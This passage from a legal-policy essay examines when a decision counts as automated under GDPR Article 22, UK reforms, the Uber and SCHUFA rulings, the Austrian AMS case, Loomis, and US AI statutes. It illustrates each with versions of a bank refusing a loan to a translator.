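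Pressure can also come from the employer. In another example from the document, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the assessors not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. This limits the assessor's freedom just as a rigid program would. But if the assessor followed the instruction without using any software, it would be strange to call the decision automated. Article 22 is poorly suited to dealing with bad instructions from employers, and the test of meaningful involvement shouldn't be extended to every way an employee can lack independence.

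The document's remaining chapters, on technology, process and governance, cover the interface, the order in which assessors see information, routine, workload, support, training and monitoring. A manager can change all of these, which makes the document more useful to a bank than WP251's few sentences. The authority thinks an organisation can generally arrange meaningful intervention well when a program follows fixed rules, such as refusing anyone below a certain income. It considers this harder with machine learning, because the assessor may be unable to see how the score came about.

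The document warns against becoming so absorbed in these arrangements that nobody asks whether the decision itself is ethical. The bank could have excellent reviewers and still have a lending policy that is unfair to self-employed people.

### The British version

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the test into British law. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The phrase in Article 22A is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. This adds a question of degree to what otherwise looks like a yes-or-no test. The more the bank's refusal follows from the translator's score, the more closely someone should look at what the officer contributed.

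The new articles also change the rules for decisions that meet the test. Article 22B keeps strict limits on fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, but the general prohibition no longer covers decisions that don't use sensitive data. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, discusses "legitimate interests" among the legal grounds for these decisions. An organisation relying on this ground has to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected, but it doesn't need their consent or a contract that requires automation.

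Article 22C still requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank could run version 6, in which software issues the refusal and nobody reviews it, without first qualifying for one of the EU's three exceptions, but the translator would have a right to human intervention afterwards.

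Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on whether particular kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement. Regulations could end years of argument about arrangements like version 5, in which the software recommends refusal and the officer signs. But ministers could also declare a cursory review sufficient, which would leave an applicant little basis for arguing that the human involvement wasn't meaningful.

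The ICO published its draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026 and will finalise it afterwards. The draft adds a section on the safeguards and material on how an organisation can tell whether its processing falls under Article 22A. It is also meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The British approach offers less protection, but it also reduces the incentive to evade it. In the EU, a bank that fits none of the exceptions must either involve a person or stop making such decisions, so it has a strong reason to overstate its officers' role. In Britain, a bank that admits a refusal was automatic only has to provide the safeguards. That admission helps applicants, who then at least know that nobody has looked at their case and that they can ask someone to.

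### Uber's drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute over drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team then examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that human involvement in the dismissals was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The dismissals therefore counted as automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about the reasoning behind them.

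The ruling is important because people were involved in the process, and the court still asked what they had contributed. It also expected Uber to supply the evidence. A driver can't find out what happened in an office in another country, so a test that required drivers to prove that the people there were inattentive would rarely help them.

The second dispute began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data out of the EU. A third decision, on automation, followed on 17 August 2026, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch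 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine was €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority objected to how Uber deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber did this temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were low. The authority classified these deactivations as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They affected drivers significantly, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money from rides.

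Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings and automatically deactivated drivers when they flagged a problem, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. PPC Land dates the practices to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) dates them to between 2020 and 2022. One form of suspected fraud was taking unnecessary detours to increase the fare. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the regulator also found Uber had not properly told drivers when software was making these decisions.

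Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would challenge it. It told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension. Gore-Langton reports that Uber also said it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber said 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which the French drivers had complained about, and the regulator has not published a total.

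The fine is legally the easier of the two cases, because if nobody took part in the decision, there is no need to ask whether anyone's part was meaningful. It also raises a question of timing. If software suspends a driver on Monday and a person reinstates them on Friday, the driver has lost a week's income. The suspension was itself a decision with serious effects, and the later review does not make it a joint decision. Huq's timing test, under which human judgment must follow the machine's classification, should therefore also require that judgment to come before the result takes effect. A person who reviews the decision after that is providing the remedy that Article 22 requires for automated decisions.

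The obvious way for Uber to comply is to have people review deactivations before they take effect. Drivers will benefit if those reviewers can and do disagree with the software. If the reviewers only confirm its recommendations, Uber will be back in the position the Amsterdam court described in 2023. Finding out which has happened takes an investigation, and in the French drivers' case six years passed between the complaint and the fine.

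### The fight over Article 22

The EU's Digital Omnibus leaves this trigger in place. The argument is about how easily an organisation may automate a decision once the trigger applies. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have reworded the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions as a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also have made one of those conditions easier to meet. A bank, for example, could have treated automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

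The first change is more than rewording, even though the conditions stayed much the same. Lawyers generally read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a list of permitted cases gives them less reason to do so. A right also belongs to a person, who can invoke it. AK Europa criticised this move away from a general ban.

The second change matters more to the translator. Under WP251, an organisation must show that it needs automation, taking into account whether a method less intrusive to privacy would do. Banks employed loan officers long before they had scoring software, so a translator could argue that automation is convenient for the bank but hardly necessary. The Commission's wording would defeat that argument. The case for that wording is that the old test is uncertain, and that a lender handling very large numbers of small applications can reasonably argue that it cannot assign a person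 to each one.

The member states' governments rejected the first change and largely accepted the second. Their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February, already kept fully automated decisions prohibited in principle, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. A second draft followed in April, after the Council's presidency had taken further account of a joint opinion on the Omnibus by the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the note accompanying this draft, says the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

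The same note, however, keeps the easier test of necessity in recital 38, under which an organisation relying on the contract exception need not show that only automated processing could have produced the decision. A version from May, in Council of the EU (2026), restates the right at the start of the recital, then adds that the possibility of a human taking the decision does not prevent the organisation from automating it. Where several equally effective automated solutions exist, the organisation should use the least intrusive one. This test compares only automated solutions, so the bank would have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective scoring programs but would not have to consider using a loan officer.

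A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not change its articles. Courts and regulators would still probably give weight to one this specific. The translator would formally keep the right, but the bank would find it easier to use the exception.

In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency listed in June the ways its text simplified the GDPR. The list covers topics from the definition of scientific research to cookie banners, but not automated decisions. The governments settled their mandate on 21 October. SCL, a British society for technology law, summarised the mandate's GDPR changes and mentioned none to Article 22. The prohibition probably survived, though a summary could easily leave out a recital. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also on netzpolitik.org. Germany's stated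 objections concerned trade secrets and lighter GDPR duties for small firms.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. The draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled 1,840 amendments to the package, and the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026). The campaign group Liberties is surprised that the Council is defending the GDPR's core protections while Parliament may be more willing to cut them. The draft report gives some reason to doubt that Parliament will cut the protections on automated decisions, but the amendments could still change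 the draft.

### The incentive to add a reviewer

Limiting the right to fully automated decisions has several advantages. A legislator can state the limit in one sentence. It doesn't burden an officer who uses a spreadsheet, a search engine or a chatbot to check a rule. It focuses on applicants whose cases no person has considered, for whom dignity and accountability give the strongest reasons for a human decision. And if the test of meaningful involvement works, the limit gives organisations a reason to employ reviewers with real power, because a proper review exempts the organisation from the restrictions.

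If the right covers only fully automated decisions, a nominal human review may exempt a bank's decisions just as a careful one would, with far less staff time. If the bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year and an officer spends ten seconds signing each refusal, the work takes about 28 hours a year. At twenty minutes a file, it takes more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. Applicants can't tell which kind of review they got unless someone checks.

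WP251 and the Amsterdam ruling address this by not counting nominal reviews. This is right in principle, but it makes the trigger much less simple. It is easy to establish whether a person took part, but establishing whether they had enough time and information, and considered the case, requires evidence about staffing, training and behaviour. The guidelines also don't specify how much time is enough. In borderline cases, the test of full automation has become a test of whether the human contributed enough, and an organisation can aim for just enough human involvement to avoid the right.

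A human review that only just counts as meaningful may leave the applicant worse off than no review. An officer might spend five minutes on the translator's file, understand the score, and have the power to approve the loan but see no reason to. If a court found this review meaningful, Article 22 would give the translator no right to express a point of view, contest the refusal or have anyone else look at it. The translator would have had all three rights if the bank had openly automated the refusal under the contract exception. A second review, after the translator had explained the irregular income, might well be more valuable than the first.

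This is a serious defect because protection drops sharply at the point where human involvement is weakest. One could reduce it by making the organisation prove that the involvement was meaningful, as the Amsterdam court in effect did. WP251 already recommends that organisations record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage, as part of the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Such records help an inspector, but a bank can document a thorough procedure that its officers have no time to follow.

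Even if nobody tried to evade the rule, conscientious reviewers with plenty of time might still follow wrong recommendations more often than they should. There is a good deal of experimental evidence of this tendency. Their decisions would count as human under the trigger because they considered the case and could have decided otherwise, even if the software changed the answer. The EU's highest court has gone some way towards accounting for the software's influence in its SCHUFA ruling, which treats a credit score as itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

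### The six loan versions under this trigger

The right clearly applies to version 6, because nobody at the bank looks at the application. It is subject to the exceptions in the EU and to the safeguards in Britain.

Version 5 could fall on either side. The description "the software recommends refusal, and the officer signs" fits several arrangements, and the conditions for meaningful involvement separate them:

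| What happens in version 5 | Condition that fails | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The officer sees only the word "refuse" | Information | Covered |
| The officer sees the file but cannot approve anyone above 8 per cent | Authority | Covered |
| The officer may approve but has never learned what the score measures | Competence | Probably covered |
| The officer may approve but has two minutes for each file | Time | Probably covered |
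| The officer has all of these and signs without opening the file | Consideration | Covered, but hard to prove |
| The officer reads the file, rings the translator and agrees with the software | None | Not covered |

In version 4 the officer weighs a score against the accounts and the valuation of the flat. This is close to WP251's example of a decision that is not solely automated, so the right would normally not apply. The score may still dominate, because the officer, like the assessor who faced a 9 for leadership, may trust the accounts less after seeing it. But the decision would count as automated only if the accounts and the valuation had no real influence on it.

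In version 3, an officer who reads only the AI summary of the file has less information than the program that wrote it, and anyone asking the Dutch authority's questions would discover this immediately. If the summary omits the translator's new two-year contract, the officer has not considered all the relevant data, which WP251 requires. That probably isn't enough to show that the human involvement was not meaningful, because the summary contains no verdict and the officer had to supply one. WP251's conditions were written for a person who checks a machine's decision, and in version 3 the machine hasn't made one. The translator therefore most likely has no claim under Article 22, even though the program's omission led to the loss of the loan.

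The same is more clearly true of version 2. The chatbot misstates the rule on irregular income, and the officer then reads the file carefully and refuses for a reason that the bank's rule does not support. The officer can meet every condition for meaningful involvement except perhaps competence, and looking up a rule would ordinarily make an officer seem more competent. Under this trigger, version 2 has the same status as version 1, in which the officer used no AI.

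## Should the right apply once AI influence passes a threshold?

A right that covers only fully automated decisions leaves out a refusal by a careful officer, even if the officer refused mainly because of the score. A threshold would bring that refusal under the right if the score influenced it enough. Courts and legislatures that have tried to define "enough" disagree about how much influence is required and how to assess it. Some look at how closely a lender's refusals follow a score, others at the score's weight relative to other criteria, and others at how little the human decision-maker contributed.

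### A credit score as a decision

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA sends lenders scores for consumers, such as an estimated probability that someone will repay a loan. It calculates a score by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has done. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

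OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Wiesbaden court feared a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA owes OQ no such information. The lender can't provide it either, because it receives the score without knowing how SCHUFA calculated it. OQ would then never learn why her score was low.

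In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as a decision. It considered three conditions in Article 22 and held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, that SCHUFA's calculation is automated, and that the score significantly affects the applicant if the lender "draws strongly" on it. For the last condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

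In this reasoning, "solely" describes how SCHUFA produced the score, and the score's influence on the bank matters only to whether the effect on the applicant is significant. The judges therefore didn't need to ask whether anyone at the bank played a meaningful part in refusing the loan. They kept the full-automation trigger in name but used a threshold of influence to extend it to joint decisions.

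The CJEU also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle rather than an opt-out, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions to cover its scoring. The most likely one relied on a German statute on credit scores, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that statute qualified. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

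It is less clear how much reliance counts as "strongly". The English version of the judgment also refers to a score that plays a "determining role", while Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, describe lenders who "rely heavily" on scores. In German, the language of the case, the judgment uses *maßgeblich* for both "strongly" and "determining", which is closer to "decisively". An officer who gave the score as much weight as the accounts might draw on it strongly without finding it decisive.

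The phrase "in almost all cases" describes a pattern of outcomes, which doesn't show how much the score influenced them. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have poor scores and the bank refuses 970 of them. The officers may be following the score, or they may be reacting to the same missed payments that lowered it, in which case they would have refused most of these applicants without it. Only the first explanation involves much AI influence, but the court didn't need to distinguish between the two.

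Another difficulty is that the ruling gives OQ rights against SCHUFA, which cannot lend her money. Someone at SCHUFA could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, which may be all she needs. But if the score is accurate and her circumstances are unusual, she needs someone at the bank to consider them. The ruling doesn't stop her from claiming that the bank's refusal was automated too, but she would have to show that nobody at the bank had a meaningful part in it.

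The reasoning fits the translator's case less well because the translator's bank runs its own model. The judges were concerned about three-party arrangements in which the party that decides cannot explain the score, whereas a bank that calculates its own scores can explain them. National courts next had to decide whether the ruling also covers a single organisation that both calculates a score and acts on it.

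### The Austrian job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a program to estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work from data including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and work history. The result placed people in a group with high, medium or low prospects, which affected the support they could get. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, people with medium prospects would have received the most funding. A counsellor would discuss the result with the job seeker and then choose the group. Counsellors could consider motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which the program did not consider.

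The Austrian data protection authority banned the program in August 2020, a few months before counsellors would have had to use it. The authority accepted that the AMS's guidelines gave counsellors the final say, but objected that nobody outside the AMS could enforce these internal instructions. It also feared that counsellors with less time for each interview would routinely adopt the program's result. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and found that the article didn't apply to the program because counsellors had the final say.

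Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court rejected this reading. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) holds that the program's result can be an automated decision even though counsellors have the final say. The lender had the final say in SCHUFA as well. If separating the calculation from the decision is a mere formality, it does not take the calculation outside Article 22. The judges accepted that training and guidelines might keep counsellors from adopting results without question, so the grouping might not rest exclusively on the program, but the program could still be decisive. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors counsellors would consider and how much these would count.

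This decision extended the SCHUFA test to a body, the AMS, that both calculated the result and used it. There was therefore no outside supplier whose secrecy might leave a gap in legal protection. If the Austrian court is right, the translator could rely on SCHUFA against a bank that uses its own model.

The lower court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, for reasons reported by PPC Land. Counsellors always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their prospects. They were trained in what the program left out, such as any detail of a person's education beyond three broad levels. They could see an explanation of each result, ask a specialist in their office to check it, and make a correction, which the program could not overwrite. The AMS also tracked these corrections so that managers could step in if a counsellor routinely accepted the program's results. The court concluded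 that the counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

These are good safeguards, but they mostly show that counsellors were able to disagree. The higher court had asked how much the program's result would count. A counsellor with a long interview, proper training and full authority might still choose the program's group nearly every time. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that, given the AMS's guidelines and controls, there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat the result as decisive. In effect, it used the test of meaningful involvement to settle a question about influence.

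Figures from practice would have been better evidence, and a pilot that began at the end of 2018 could have supplied them. But The International reports that the AMS had to delete everything related to the program in autumn 2020, presumably including any record of how often counsellors had changed a result. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive the program and that today one would probably use AI instead of its regression calculations. The ruling may not have ended the legal dispute. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a database entry by the EU agency for living and working conditions, notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

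### Proving that a score was used

A later Austrian case shows how hard it can be to prove influence. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a customer's score with a credit agency. Such companies check scores before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a poor score can lead to an automatic refusal. In 2021 the customer asked the agency for information about his data, and the dispute eventually centred on whether the agency had to explain the logic behind the score. The data protection authority and the Federal Administrative Court both sided with him. The court thought it was enough that such scores were a decisive factor in how the agency's clients treated their customers.

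The agency questioned whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) agreed with the agency that the possibility that a company used the score is not enough. A court must identify a specific decision about the person, then establish that the score was decisive for it and that the decision had a significant effect.

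Legally this makes sense, because some of the agency's clients may look up a score and ignore it. But the customer then needs evidence of what another company did with his score seven years earlier before he can get the agency to explain a score that may have counted against him. A threshold measured case by case will often leave the affected person to find such evidence unless the law makes someone else produce it, as the Amsterdam court did when it expected Uber to show what its staff had contributed.

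### A risk score at sentencing

An American court had already set a threshold for criminal sentences. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

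In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider risk scores at sentencing, within limits. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may use it to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but not as the deciding factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the report containing the scores must warn them about the program's limitations. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the sentencing judge had said it would have been the same without the scores.

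That statement is a claim about AI influence, but it came from the judge, who could hardly have said anything else without undermining the sentence, and who may not have known how much influence the score had. The duty to name other factors is also easy to meet. Almost every criminal case has something that would support a severe sentence, such as the seriousness of the offence or an earlier conviction, and a judge can sincerely list these factors even when the score made the difference.

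*Loomis* limits how a judge may use a score and gives the defendant a ground for appeal, but it does not create a separate right to have another person decide without the score.

### What the statutes count

Legislators and regulators have drafted their own thresholds, mostly for companies and public agencies. Some trigger human review, while others trigger only a notice or an audit.

| Law | Wording | What counts | What follows |
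|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 after SCHUFA | A lender "draws strongly" on a score | How far the decision depends on the score | A ban with three exceptions, all of which require human intervention on request |
| California: privacy regulations, duties from 1 January 2027 | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Whether a person was properly involved | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
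| New York City: Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | "Substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | Whether the output outweighs each other criterion or overrules the rest | A bias audit and notice, with no right to human review |
| Colorado: 2024 act, since replaced | "Substantial factor" | Whether the output could alter the outcome | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible |
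| Colorado: 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 | "Materially influence" | Whether the output was more than trivial and affected the outcome | Notice, an explanation, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Canada: federal directive | "Assist or replace" human judgment | Whether the system plays a part in the judgment | An impact assessment and notice, with a final human decision at the two highest impact levels |
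| Australia: privacy act, from 10 December 2026 | "Substantially and directly related" to a decision | How closely the program's task is connected to the decision | A description in the organisation's privacy policy |

California's regulations apply when a business uses technology to substantially replace human decision-making, but this hardly sets a threshold for AI influence. A business does this if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the translator's officer meets these conditions, it makes no difference how strongly the score affected the refusal. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, such as a score that serves as a key factor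 in someone's judgment. The state's privacy agency dropped this wording in 2025 after strong objections from business.

New York City's law covers hiring and promotion, and its rules come closest to a numerical test. An employer is covered if it relies on a score, tag or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Oddly, this covers an employer that gives the score 30 per cent of the weight and seven other criteria 10 per cent each, but not one that gives the score 45 per cent and an interview 55 per cent. The stated weight may also be a poor measure of influence, because if most candidates do about equally well in the interview, the score will determine who gets the job.

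Australia's rule covers a program that does something substantially and directly related to making a decision, even if it doesn't make the decision or outweigh other factors. This could well include scoring a loan application that an officer then decides. But the organisation only has to describe such uses in its privacy policy, along with the kinds of personal information involved. The translator would learn that the bank uses software for lending decisions, but not whether it affected this one.

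Broader wording thus tends to come with lighter duties. Requiring a full human review for everything that Australia's wording covers would impose a large cost on banks and agencies, since many of them use software somewhere in nearly every file. Canada partly avoids this trade-off by linking its duties to how much is at stake.

### Colorado's two drafts

Colorado changed its wording before the law took effect. Under the 2024 act, an AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make an important decision and could alter the outcome. The state postponed the act's start from February 2026 to 30 June. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the Attorney General confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026),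 a law firm's note for clients, gives the replacement's starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The output must be more than a minimal ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The old test required only that the output be able to alter the outcome, so one could apply it by looking at how a bank's system worked. The new test seems to require evidence about the particular decision, and the need for such evidence caused trouble in the Austrian credit case.

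The act still matters for joint decisions because it treats human involvement as a remedy. Unlike Article 22, it would let the translator ask for a human review even if a careful officer had already considered the file, as long as the score had materially influenced the refusal. The reviewer must be trained for the task, know the main factors behind the output and have the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The bank would have to describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days of the refusal.

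These duties have two large qualifications. The bank must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender with many small loans might argue that reviews rarely are. Only the Attorney General can enforce the duties, so the translator could complain but not sue under the act.

The act allows the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" through rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two alternative standards and set a public hearing for 26 October. Both start from the same presumption. An output such as a score or recommendation is presumed to have materially influenced the decision under three conditions:

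- it concerns the individual;
- the decision maker reviews it before or while deciding, or the organisation uses it to screen the information that reaches the decision maker;
- it is consistent with the outcome.

This makes the threshold much easier to apply. The Attorney General would have to show only that the officer saw the score and that the refusal agreed with it, not what went on in the officer's mind. The bank, which has the records, would then have to show that the score had little influence on the refusal.

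The two standards differ in how the bank could show this. Under the first, a factor is minimal only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and a score is not minimal merely because other factors mattered more. The bank could show that the officer recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score, never looked at it, or decided against it. It could also show that another documented rule, which it applied consistently, settled the matter. The office gives the example of a minimum grade average.

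Under the second standard, a factor is minimal if it was not substantial, and it may be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role. The bank could point out that the officer reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with it, and that the officer had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

This second list is very close to the usual conditions for meaningful human involvement. If the bank can rebut the presumption by showing that a competent officer read the file, the threshold adds little to a full-automation trigger. The threshold is also weakest when the other evidence points both ways, because a score is most likely to change the result in those cases, yet the bank could always say that the other evidence supported its decision. The translator's accounts, with good months and bad ones, are consistent with either a refusal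 or an approval. The first standard avoids this problem because an officer who has read everything must still show a judgment formed without the score.

### Employers who decide for themselves

Under all these laws, the organisation that uses the technology is the first to decide whether the law applies. Its own lawyers make that judgement by considering how much the output counts. New York City's experience suggests that few organisations will conclude that the law applies.

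For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the city's law requires. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and the required notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it in a way that falls below the threshold. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider, such as an applicant who finds no notice, can't tell whether an employer is following the law or ignoring it. An employer that decides the software's score never outweighs the interview doesn't have to publish anything, including that conclusion.

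The study covers one city and one kind of decision, and a missing audit costs an employer less than an unlawful lending system might cost a bank. Still, the problem can arise without bad faith, because a lawyer can reasonably advise that a company is below the threshold when the wording is uncertain and the company holds the facts. That advice is easier to give if the company can set the weights itself. Under New York's rules, an employer could avoid the law by reducing a score's weight from 40 to 30 per cent and raising the interview's to 35, even if it kept hiring the same people.

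A duty to publish the reasons for claiming an exemption would help, as would a duty to tell every applicant whether an AI system produced an output specific to their case, whatever its influence. Neither duty requires measuring that influence first.

### Three ways to refuse the translator

If each law applied to the translator's bank, their wordings would lead to different answers for versions 3, 4 and 5 of the loan example.

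Version 5, in which the software recommends refusal and the officer signs, is the easiest to bring under a threshold. If the bank refuses nearly everyone the software would refuse, the SCHUFA test is probably met. That could be true even if the officer reads the file, rings the translator and then agrees with the software, although a full-automation trigger would treat this as a human decision. The Austrian court that cleared the AMS might disagree, because it gave great weight to counsellors' powers. In Colorado the presumption would apply. To rebut it under the first standard, the careful officer would have to show a judgment independent of the recommendation. Under the second, the careful reading would probably be enough. In California the translator would have a claim only if the officer had signed without a proper review.

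In version 4 the officer weighs the score against the accounts and the valuation of the flat. Suppose the officer looks at the 11 per cent first, then reads the accounts and concludes that the income is too irregular. New York's method would require the bank to compare the score's weight with that of each other factor, but officers seldom assign weights, so the bank could give whatever answer suited it. Colorado's first standard would probably cover the refusal, since the officer saw the score before deciding and agreed with it, but the second probably would not. SCHUFA would require evidence of how often officers approve people with poor scores. If they approve a third of such applicants, the score is hardly decisive in the bank's practice, although it may have been decisive in the translator's case.

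A rule based on the bank's general practice can therefore miss a person the score harmed. It can also cover someone the score didn't harm, because a bank that almost always follows its scores may have refused one applicant for an unrelated reason, such as forged payslips. The Austrian requirement of a concrete decision guards against this second mistake, but only by making the applicant's claim harder to prove.

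Version 3 is the hardest case for a threshold. If the officer would have approved the loan after reading about the contract that the AI summary omits, the omission changed the outcome, and AI influence can't be greater than that. But the summary doesn't recommend a decision, so nobody can calculate how often officers follow it. It also isn't a score, tag or ranking of the kind that New York's rules cover. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, and both draft standards repeat the exclusion.

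The exclusion might be narrower than it looks. Under the draft rules, an output can count if it contains an "inference", which includes any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A summary that lists twelve monthly payments would be excluded, but one that calls the translator's income "unstable" characterises it, and so arguably does more than summarise. The translator's rights might then depend on that one word, and the missing contract, which caused the harm, would be irrelevant. A better rule would cover any output that selects the evidence about an individual case. The draft presumption already covers outputs that screen what a decision maker sees, so treating a summary the same way when the officer doesn't read the original file would be a small step.

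### Vagueness and evasion

The usual objection to a threshold is that nobody knows in advance where it lies. A bank has to decide whether to set up a review process before any court has defined "strongly" or "materially", and applicants have to decide whether to complain with even less information. But a right triggered only by full automation has much the same problem if nominal reviews don't count as human involvement, because someone then has to judge whether the reviewer contributed enough. Under a threshold, the uncertainty is about how much the software contributed. This may be worse overall, since an inspector can check most of the conditions for meaningful involvement, but measuring influence requires knowing what the person would have decided without the software.

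A threshold makes the simplest form of evasion less useful. A bank that adds an officer to sign refusals gains nothing if the officer follows the software. It has to find another way to avoid the right, and different wordings of the threshold encourage different methods, none of which helps the person affected. Under New York's rules, an employer has a reason to adjust weights on paper. Under *Loomis*, a judge has a reason to list other grounds for the decision. Under the exclusion for summaries, a bank has a reason to replace its score with a paragraph that hints at the same conclusion.

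Colorado's first standard encourages a better practice, because the surest way for the bank to rebut the presumption is to have officers read the file and record a judgment before the software shows them the score. Even if the bank did this only to escape the law, the translator would get a human decision, and the bank would have a record of how often the score changed an officer's mind. The bank could cheat by having officers enter "refuse" on every doubtful file after ten seconds and reconsider only those with good scores. But an inspector could detect that fairly easily from the times and the number of provisional refusals that became approvals.

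## How can the AI's influence on a decision be measured?

Whether a refusal crosses a threshold of AI influence depends on how it compares with a hypothetical decision, the one the same officer would have made about the translator's file without seeing the score.

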